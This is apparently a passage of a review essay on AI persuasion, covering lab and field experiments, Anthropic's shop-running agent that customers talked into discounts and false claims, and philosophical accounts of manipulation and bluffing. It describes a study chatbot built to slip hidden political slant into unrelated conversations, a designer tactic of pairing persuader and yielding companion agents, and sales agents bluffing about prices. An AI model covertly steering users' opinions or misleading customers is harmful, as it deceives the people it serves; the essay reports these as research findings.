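The person's side of the conversation matters too. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published under the same title in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was a person and others believed it was an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's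 view.

People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less. They disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Defending an opinion requires people to think of reasons for it, which strengthens the opinion.

In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Some said it could not really hold an opinion, and others said its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying when the other side cannot change its view.

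To test this, the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. In both cases, participants argued more and the AI lost some of its advantage. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they could not answer. These results are good evidence that arguing back is part of the explanation, at least for everyday preferences. Tomaino's account gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

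The effect does not always appear. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports on a study in which AI reduced doubtful beliefs about equally whether or not people thought it was a person. People may have less reason to argue back when the subject is mostly factual and their partner knows more about it.

It also cannot easily explain why the debaters lost, since participants in those experiments did not know which partners were machines, though they may have guessed. Participants rated the models that had to write like debaters as more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, but those models also persuaded less. Some of the drop in persuasion could have come from people arguing back more, but participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell further, by about 11.8 points each.

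### A second agent that gives way

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), a GPT-4.1 agent encouraged 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or more balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second agent called Yuu took part as another person to be persuaded. Yuu was sceptical at first, but accepted the advice in the third of five turns in two of these groups and never accepted it in the other. Some people also chatted with Yuu about their daily habits beforehand.

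| Yuu's role | Chat beforehand | Change in attitude compared with having no Yuu |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way | Yes | +0.27 |
| Gives way | No | −0.16 |
| Never gives way | Yes | −0.36 |

These differences, on a five-point scale, come from the comparisons that Sasaki and Inaba report. Only the last is statistically significant. A stubborn companion made the persuader less effective, but one who gave way was not reliably better than no companion, so the paper's title overstates the result.

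Yuu's timing did affect people. Looking back over the conversation, participants said that their own acceptance had jumped in the turn when Yuu agreed. When Yuu had chatted with them first, their attitudes changed by 0.63 points more if Yuu gave way than if Yuu held out. This is consistent with conformity, the tendency to go along with others in the same position. But before they began, participants had practised judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion, which may have drawn their attention to the moment Yuu agreed.

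The result seems to conflict with Tomaino's, where an AI that could change its mind was less persuasive. But the persuadable AI in Tomaino's study was the person's opponent, which gave people a reason to argue back. Here it was a companion, and seeing it yield showed people that agreement was reasonable. A designer could use both effects by pairing a persuader that seems immovable with a companion that seems persuadable. Whether that would wrong the user is a separate question, but the user would at least need to know that one designer controlled both.

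### Does learning about models make people harder to persuade?

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and people who used it often were harder to persuade. Two teams have tried to make people more resistant to this kind of persuasion.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and then choose the reply that would earn a higher reward. The examples include stereotypes, manipulative messages and emotional appeals. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Afterwards, each of the 274 participants met one of three agents: one that asked for a charitable donation, one that simply tried to get money out of them, or a booking assistant that promoted certain hotels.

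The tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42 per cent. If half of the comparison group were persuaded, about 37 per cent of the tutorial group would be. The evidence is weak (p = 0.045), and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 1 per cent to one of almost two-thirds. The examples of manipulation alone could also have caused the reduction, without any understanding of how models learn.

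Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a much shorter intervention. Before talking to a model about politics, some of their 3,208 American participants read, in a few sentences, that language models can sound confident, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. Participants discussed housing with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second.

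The researchers' main estimate is that the warning cut the change in opinion by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent). In points, the reduction was about 2 (interval 0.7 to 3.4). The average change among people without a warning was 8.4 points, so a 2-point reduction is only a quarter of it, and whether the warning halved the change depends on how one combines the results. In the second experiment alone, the effect of the general warning narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The warning seems to help, but the size of its effect is less certain than the main estimate suggests.

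Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue for, but this had no measurable effect beyond that of the general warning. *Just the Facts* likewise found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. Knowing that a model is trying to persuade them may therefore matter less to people than knowing that it can select its facts. The topics also differ, and Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that warnings may work differently when the argument concerns facts instead of political attitudes.

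It is also unclear whether people become better judges or just harder to persuade. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, but the experiments did not compare honest with misleading persuasion. In Fan and colleagues' study, fewer people gave in to the charity's agent as well as to the one whose only goal was money. If the same happened with conspiracy theories, a warning would protect people from a chatbot that invents evidence but also make them less willing to listen to one that corrects it.

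## Influence observed outside the laboratory

Nearly everyone in the persuasion experiments had agreed to take part and stayed to hear the argument. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. If a conversation persuades 13 of every 100 people who have it, but only one person in 100 has it, it persuades 13 people in 10,000. Most laboratory trials measure only acceptance, because the researchers make sure participants receive the message.

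### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both steps. They built a chatbot with features that people expect from a commercial assistant, such as web search and voice, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled. They spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, with payment for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

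| Group | People | Chatbot during the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view when it found an opening | Unrelated topic |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Argued directly against the person's view |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |

The issue was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues expected opinions on it to be easy to change, because politicians rarely discuss it and similar ideas have had support in both parties. It also relates to everyday subjects like work and money. For people with no opinion, the chatbot took a randomly chosen side.

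The chatbot had a hidden instruction to mention basic income in passing when a conversation turned to jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, and to add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this only once per conversation and had to leave the idea out if it did not fit. A second model checked whether each mention sounded natural. If a reply's closing paragraph contained a forced mention, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

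The chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income, and did so in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's 92,308 conversations. The researchers had expected almost everyone to encounter the argument at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and suggestions for economic topics to the chatbot's home page for all three groups. Even so, 40 per cent of the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the argument, although participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week. A survey experiment could not have revealed this, because its participants discuss whatever topic researchers assign.

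The effects on opinion, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets, were:

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall shift, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Overall shift, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

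The last row shows the result if the question about a monthly payment is counted as a referendum, with neutral answers as votes against. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the overall shift of 0.034 is a little stronger, but that shift is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test. With a two-sided test, it would be borderline.

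The tenfold difference between the two methods probably exaggerates the advantage of an open conversation, because people answered the questions immediately after that conversation, whereas many in the other group had last encountered the hidden argument weeks earlier. Such effects fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the hidden effect was 0.099. This fits the idea that the effect fades, but these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

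### Why the mentions did so little

Rarity explains only part of the small effect. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the chance of encountering the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 among people the argument reached, which is still a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

The researchers also used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. This is probably because each mention of basic income was so short. The sentences about it typically came to 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, which left little room for the facts that seem to make models persuasive.

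An earlier test on the same platform produced a larger effect without open persuasion. Paid participants discussed social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to be either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore shift opinions when the user is already discussing the subject.

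Some users noticed the hidden persuasion. They agreed slightly more than the control group that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale. But they trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. The evidence that hidden persuasion drives users away therefore comes from what people said they would do, though the payments may have kept them from leaving.

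Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people into a persuasive conversation. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise its subject more often or argue harder, and both are easier to notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people quickly noticed. Velez and colleagues add that outside auditors could detect a hidden instruction by sending a chatbot the same questions over time and looking for a political change in its answers.

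### Getting people to talk

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder. According to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, researchers at Yale showed 8,000 people on Facebook an offer of a dollar to discuss politics with an AI, and 73 exchanged at least two turns with it. This widely repeated figure appears to come from research by Chen and colleagues at Yale.

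In one of their survey experiments, a chatbot raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. If the 73 people on Facebook had responded similarly, the policy would have gained nine or ten supporters. The response rate below 1 per cent is weak evidence that people object to talking to an AI in particular, because they scroll past most advertisements. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a survey in the United States and Britain, average willingness to take part in political outreach was 3.58 and 3.80 on a seven-point scale, only slightly below the midpoint.

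AI persuasion can be inexpensive even when few people respond. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The difficulty is finding enough people who will talk to it, because a chatbot needs each person to reply, while a television advertisement can reach millions who did not ask to see it.

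*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a second figure, taken from a CBS News report on campaigns that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign said that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand voters targeted. The campaign reported these numbers itself, and there was no matching group texted by human volunteers, so it is unclear whether the chatbot did worse than a person would have.

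People also choose which political messages they encounter, a tendency called selective exposure. Those who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in politics than most people, and Velez and colleagues point out that the opinions of such people tend to be the hardest to change. They cite an analysis of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, in which about 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation.

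Selection affects experiments too. Tadepalli suggests that people who volunteer to discuss an issue may not hold their opinions very strongly. This could inflate effects on behaviour as well as on opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but warns that such engagement may be hard to achieve outside a paid survey.

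Competing messages are a further obstacle. In a typical experiment participants hear only from the chatbot, but during an election they also see the other side's advertisements and hear from friends and the news. Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion were as powerful in practice as in studies, some sign of it should have appeared by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, with Republicans responsible for about 90 per cent of it, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

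These observations are much weaker evidence than the eight-week experiment. The failure of an AI-made advertisement is little evidence about conversation, which is a different form of persuasion. Many things besides advertising decide an election, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the AI-generated advertisements. The influence operations failed mainly because they didn't find an audience, which supports the argument about attention but doesn't show whether they could have persuaded one.

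### Effects that could escape notice

An influence could matter even if it were too small to see in election results. The eight-week experiment could not distinguish a 1-point shift in a referendum from no shift. Detecting one reliably would take about 37,000 people at the final survey, some 14 times as many as took part. Such a shift would also be invisible in an election where the polls were wrong by four points.

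If half of all voters used the same assistant and it moved one in every 100 of those users from no to yes in a referendum, the gap between the two sides would change by one percentage point, enough to reverse a close result. Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as the ones they found could matter in a close election. Their chatbot argued against each person's own view, so it moved people in opposite directions, whereas a company trying to change a result would push everyone the same way.

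The experiment may also have tested the wrong kind of opportunity for persuasion, because people who consult an assistant every day bring up subjects themselves, as in the test about social media, and the assistant doesn't have to introduce them. Elections are a small part of what people discuss. In the analysis of Claude conversations, 5.75 per cent touched on the broader category of politics, public policy or social issues. People who start talking may also stay longer than they have to. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

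Models are also changing faster than the evidence about them. Only 28 per cent of participants in the field experiment used the stronger of its two models, Claude Sonnet 5, and the rest used only DeepSeek V3.2. When Velez and colleagues tested both in open conversations beforehand, Claude moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek by 0.56. The researchers also relied on instructions alone, while a determined company could train a model to persuade. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, warns that published studies lag behind the latest models and may not bring out their full abilities. GPT-4o, for instance, ranked higher against human users in a covert experiment on Reddit than in OpenAI's own test. Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is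 between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

An effect on elections could be too small to see, but that does not make one likely. The field experiment limits how large the effect could be when an assistant makes brief remarks about a policy that the user had not asked about. The top of its confidence interval, 0.07 standard deviations, is only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. That limit does not apply to someone who regularly asks an assistant what to think about immigration or tax and gets slanted answers, and the social media test gives some reason to expect a larger effect there.

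### Customers who talk the agent round

When an agent controls money or goods, the people who use it have a reason to persuade it. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the messaging service Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom immediately tried to make it misbehave.

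Claudius refused to supply harmful items, but customers could easily talk it into lowering its prices. It handed out many discount codes and let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered staff 25 per cent off when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius, apparently just as easy to persuade to be strict, agreed that this was an excellent point and announced an end to the codes, but was offering them again within days.

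If a shop buys an item for $8 and sells it for $10, a 25 per cent discount lowers the price to $7.50 and turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. A seller who can keep the item for the next customer would do better to refuse. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Such training prepares a model to find out what people want and provide it, which is useful for discovering a good trade. It is much less useful for deciding how to divide the gains, because the customer would rather have every dollar the seller keeps.

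Some of Claudius's losses had causes other than helpfulness. It priced metal cubes without checking what they had cost, and it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. It also had instructions to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers paid more and waited longer as a result, but the quotes were more realistic, and weeks with a loss became rare.

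Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity had only changed form. Anthropic doubts that the manager helped, and notes that it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A required cost check is harder for customers to argue their way around than a second agent that also tends to please them.

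The shop was still easy to exploit. An employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claudius later announced that another employee had been elected the actual chief executive. Both agents were ready to agree on a fixed price for a future purchase of onions until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, they found ways to get free goods.

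It is unclear what caused the improvement between the two phases, because Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions, and employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. Randomly giving some shops a manager and others only the new procedures would separate those effects. But a designed bargaining task would probably not have included a disputed vote or a contract for onions, because researchers decide in advance what people can ask for. The shop's customers had no such limits, and their unusual requests were not always bad for business. The tungsten cubes began as one employee's joke and lost the shop a lot of money in the first phase, but it sold some of them at a profit in the second.

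## What, if anything, is wrong with a machine that persuades

A chatbot that openly argues against conspiracy theories changes far more minds than one that slips remarks about basic income into conversations on other topics, yet many people would find the second more objectionable. If they are right, whether a machine's persuasion is wrong depends on more than how much influence it has. Philosophers have mostly looked at how an influence works, and they call the suspect kind manipulation.

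### What makes influence manipulative

Robert Noggle's article on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins with Irving, who has tried and failed to reason Tonya into doing what he wants. He might now charm her, exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, nag her, undermine her confidence in her own judgement or threaten to sulk. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

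Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too strict. Subliminal advertising would fit the definition if it worked as people imagine, because an unnoticed message would sell a drink without the buyer thinking about it. But Irving's exaggerations would not, because Tonya thinks about them before she gives in. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include too much. A graphic picture of the dangers of smoking may tell a smoker nothing new, and a smart suit at an interview is poor evidence of how someone dresses on other days, but neither is obviously manipulative.

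Several philosophers have responded that manipulation makes reasoning go wrong without bypassing it. In Massimo Renzo's version, a manipulator exploits someone's ability to respond to reasons so that they respond badly. Irving's exaggerations fit this description because they work only if Tonya weighs them. This account also suits chatbots better than the idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning, because people consciously read what a chatbot writes. But reasons can be moral, practical or based on a person's own beliefs, and Noggle points out that the theory has to specify which ones matter. A chatbot that exaggerates the risks of smoking gives the smoker a false belief but may also get them to do what they have most reason to do.

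In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) focus on secrecy. They define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. Manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues consider the threat to autonomy the deeper harm. People who don't know about an influence cannot allow for it when they decide.

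Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can also be completely open. In an example borrowed from Anne Barnhill, a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels her trip out of guilt. This can work even if she sees what he is doing. In another example, a marketing expert knows exactly why she is seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had not planned to have children, but the advertisements make her doubt this anyway.

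A defender of the secrecy view can reply that neither woman was manipulated. If the daughter could have resisted, she acted on a bad reason she had a chance to examine. If she could not, her father coerced her.

Klenk also raises an objection that does not depend on these examples. If an influence has to stay hidden to be manipulative, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops manipulating when the buyer sees through him, even though he has not changed his behaviour. Some users of the hidden political chatbot did become suspicious of it, so on the strict version of the secrecy view, the same sentence could manipulate one user but not another. Defenders could reply that trying to hide the influence is enough, which explains the salesman's case but not the father's.

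Another account treats manipulation as trickery. On this view, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation and attention should go to what is relevant. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of one of these standards, as Shakespeare's Iago does when he fills Othello with unfounded suspicion. The account also covers a persuader who says nothing false but directs attention away from the most important facts.

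Nagging is a difficult case for this account. A teenager can nag a parent into buying a new phone without giving the parent any false belief. Noggle's more recent answer is that nagging works by causing a different mistake, in which the parent gives in against their better judgement. That may happen, but a parent could also correctly decide that ending the nagging is worth the price of a phone.

Nagging fits more easily into an account of manipulation based on pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced that a drug is necessary but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. This pressure goes beyond argument without amounting to coercion. But Iago can deceive Othello without pressing him to do anything, so pressure cannot explain all manipulation either. Most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure consider it only one form of manipulation.

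Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure fits the examples best, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for both. That matters little for judging chatbots, because a tester can check separately whether an agent misleads people and whether it wears them down, and either finding would be a reason to change it.

### Can a program without intentions manipulate?

Philosophers developed these accounts for people, who have intentions. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes one way to apply them to machines, which is to say that calling an algorithm manipulative is imprecise and that the real manipulators are its designers or their employers. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander took a similar position in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (1999). They say that if a slot machine tempts people to gamble away their savings, its makers and buyers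 are responsible, along with the gamblers, but the machine is not.

This works well if the designers chose the method of persuasion. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that systems can learn manipulative behaviour that nobody intended, for example when developers train them to imitate people. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries different notifications and screen layouts and keeps whichever sell more products or win more votes. It might settle on messages that make users feel guilty, even though nobody at the company had thought of that.

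One could say that manipulation never requires intention, or that the algorithm's influence is not manipulation because the algorithm has no intentions. Noggle expects many people to find both answers unappealing. Others say that machines manipulate in a looser sense.

Klenk offers another solution by defining manipulation as careless influence. On this definition, people manipulate someone if they try to make that person do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons for it. The father's guilt trip is manipulative if he would have used it whether or not his daughter learned anything about New York from it.

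If the definition applied to programs directly, every persuasive program might count as careless, because programs don't care about anything. Asking whether the designers were careless is more useful. Suppose a team trains a model only to change people's opinions as much as possible and never examines how it does so. The team may not intend the model to use tricks, but the training rewards any that work, and the team has taken no care to prevent them.

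Klenk's definition can also apply to a persuader who tells the truth. Suppose a campaign instructs its chatbot to use accurate, relevant facts, but only because facts worked best in its tests. The campaign would have used flattery if that had worked better, so its conduct seems to count as manipulative. But the voter gets the same reasons a conscientious campaign would have given, and has little to complain about. Klenk can accept this, because the definition covers only the manipulator's action and does not make every such action wrong.

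### True reasons, whoever gives them

Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, unlike manipulation, which deceives them. If this distinction is right, it should not matter whether the reasons come from a person or a machine. A correct warning that two medicines are dangerous together is just as good a reason to stop taking them when it comes from a chatbot as when it comes from a pharmacist.

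This permissive view follows a standard position in medical ethics. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that ethicists have usually considered rational persuasion permissible because it respects people's ability to reason. Keeping a good argument from people because a machine produced it could be disrespectful, since it assumes that they cannot judge the argument for themselves. Critics may also be too quick to suspect manipulation when someone reaches a conclusion the critics dislike after talking to a chatbot, since that person may simply have been wrong before.

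The view requires the reasons to be true, relevant and open to inspection, so it is less permissive than it first appears. El-Sayed and colleagues say that sound arguments in a language or jargon the listener does not understand are not rational persuasion. Speed could prevent inspection too. In the experiments with champion debaters, the models without limits made about 37 factual claims per conversation. In a typical 14-minute conversation, that leaves around 23 seconds per claim, including the time to read and reply. Hardly anyone would check each claim at that pace, even though they could in principle.

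A defender of the permissive view can reply that people rarely check what their doctor or a textbook tells them either. They trust the source, which is reasonable if it is reliable. In those experiments, however, people could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims. The permissive view can therefore justify how an honest machine behaves, but it gives users no way to recognise that the machine is honest.

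A persuader can also mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to present. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among the mechanisms that contribute to harmful persuasion. Not every persuader has to be balanced, however. People expect a lawyer in court to argue for one side, but they may not expect it of an assistant they normally consult for neutral information.

### The objection from power

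Suppose a chatbot tells the truth, gives the important counterarguments and discloses its goal. It also never tires, has much more information than the person it is talking to, and holds similar conversations with millions of others. One can still object that nobody should have so much influence over what other people think, however honestly they use it.

In an example from Noggle's article, someone keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for themselves and has made it clear that they don't want to hear them. Noggle does not think this is manipulation, but it does seem excessive. So an honest persuader can do something wrong without manipulating anybody. Human persuaders eventually have to stop, but a chatbot can continue until the user, tired rather than convinced, agrees just to end the conversation.

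The reply that users can close the window works well for a chatbot they choose to open, but less well for one built into software they need for work. A defender of the permissive view can accept this and add that a persuader must stop when asked.

The chatbot's greater knowledge is harder to object to, since people consult doctors and teachers because they know more. Knowledge about the user raises a different concern, because knowing that someone is anxious could help a manipulator choose what to frighten them with. The evidence so far gives this concern limited support. Simon notes that in one very large experiment, tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics did little to make models more persuasive. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation, because it can make an argument more relevant. For example, someone with a history of burnout has a special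 reason to take a break from work.

Reaching a large audience is not wrong in itself, since books and broadcasters also reach millions. But everyone can read the same book and critics can publish a reply to it, whereas they can't respond to a private conversation with a machine unless the user shares it. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the lack of human review of these vast numbers of conversations as one reason for caution.

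Scale can also increase the effect of honest mistakes on public opinion. A thousand human advisers will make different mistakes, and some of the effects will cancel out, but a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, however sincerely the company tries to be accurate.

The most convincing part of the argument from power is the objection to scale, which concerns how much influence one organisation has over public debate. Individual users cannot make this objection about their own conversations, because a voter who receives good reasons is not wronged when a million others receive them too. Making the chatbot more honest would not remove the concern. Competition between models might help. Limiting how many people a chatbot can talk to would also reduce its influence, but it would restrict a chatbot that corrects false beliefs as much as one that spreads them. The permissive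 view can therefore be right about what a persuader owes each person and still leave open how much persuasion one company should control.

### Principles for designers, 25 years apart

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander judge persuasive technology by its designers' motives, its methods and its outcomes. They propose eight principles:

- The intended outcome should be one that would be ethical without the technology.
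- The motives should be ones that would be ethical in ordinary persuasion.
- Designers must take responsibility for all reasonably predictable outcomes.
- The technology must respect users' privacy at least as much as its designers respect their own.
- Anything that passes personal information to third parties needs close scrutiny.
- Designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
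- The technology must not misinform people.
- Designers should not try to persuade anyone of something that they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, instead distinguish process harms from outcome harms. Process harms come from manipulative methods, which damage a person's autonomy or thinking even if the result is good. Outcome harms are bad results of either manipulation or rational persuasion. For instance, someone might develop an eating disorder after a model gives them sound reasons to eat more healthily.

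El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harms partly because outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also think people agree more that manipulation is harmful than on which outcomes are harmful, and that designers can address the process more easily than the outcomes. Preventing manipulation should also prevent some bad outcomes, since people make worse choices when someone exploits their biases.

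Well-meant lies are wrong under both approaches. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine a bathroom scale that understates a teenage girl's weight to reduce her risk of an eating disorder. They reject it because it misinforms her, and add that she may stop trusting such devices if she finds out. El-Sayed and colleagues would consider misrepresentation manipulative if it was likely to degrade her decision-making, even if it protected her health.

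The two papers treat motives differently. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander describe three people who urge a stranger to eat more fruit. One wants to improve the stranger's life, another wants to sell fruit from the family farm, and the third secretly hopes that the stranger will eat a bad piece and become ill. All three could give the same sound arguments and differ only in their motives. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by their methods and likely effects, without mentioning the designer's motives. This makes their definition easier to apply to a model that has learned a trick nobody intended. But sound arguments would not count as manipulative even if the person giving them hoped the stranger would become ill. If the stranger did become ill, that would be an outcome harm from rational persuasion.

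The 1999 principles are also more lenient about secrecy. Most campaigns believe in their causes, so they could claim that disclosure would undermine an ethical goal. The last principle offers little protection, because committed campaigners would probably be happy to be persuaded of their own views. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander intend the principles to work together, and treat a violation as a reason for closer scrutiny, not automatic condemnation. They allow that a father who smokes might design something to stop his son from smoking, even if he would not accept the same persuasion himself.

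Scale creates a problem for their principle about predictable outcomes. In their example, a stranger dies of a rare allergy after being persuaded to eat a kumquat. They say the persuader is not responsible because nobody could reasonably have predicted the death. But suppose one person in 100,000 will react dangerously to some diet advice. A friend who gives it to one person can call a bad reaction unforeseeable, but a company whose chatbot gives it to two million people should expect about 20 such reactions.

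### Bluffing someone who never agreed to play

A ban on misinformation would rule out much ordinary haggling. In a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article, Albert Carr defended bluffing in business by comparing it to poker. He argued that business has its own "game ethics" (quoted in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*) and that a bluff in poker does not reflect badly on the player. Nobody expects poker players to follow the moral rules they follow elsewhere.

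The outline *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”* separates Carr's claims about how business works from his moral conclusion. Carr says many or most business people accept practices that break ordinary moral rules, and that they need these practices to succeed, so he concludes that the practices are legitimate. That conclusion does not follow without a further premise about the person on the other side. The Theology of Work Project points out that bluffing seems acceptable because people assume everyone knows it may happen.

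Poker players meet this condition because they choose to sit down, know that others will bluff, and can bluff in return. Two companies whose purchasing agents bargain every month may have a similar understanding, but a customer who asks a shop's chatbot for its best price may not. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander observe that people expect other people to be dishonest sometimes, but do not expect dishonesty from technology and have no instinct for detecting it there. If that is still true, a customer may be less prepared for a bluff from a machine than from a salesman.

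Suppose a sales agent would accept $700 for a bicycle but tells every customer that its lowest price is $900. An experienced buyer assumes this is a bluff and bargains the price down to $750. A less experienced buyer believes it and pays $900. Carr's defence applies to the first buyer but not to the second, who didn't know they were playing a game and paid $150 more.

The customer knows that the agent wants to sell a bicycle and agreed to bargain over the price, but agreeing to bargain does not mean agreeing to be told false things. An agent can refuse to reveal its lowest price, start high and concede slowly without saying anything untrue. Pinocchio and the other three agents in the first IAGO experiment negotiated without ever lying.

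Carr could answer that honest negotiators lose. Some evidence supports this. The agent that pretended to share people's preferences won the most points in the 2017 competition, but in Zhu and colleagues' tests, agents that lied more did only slightly better. Even if a bluff is profitable, that gives the other person no reason to accept it.

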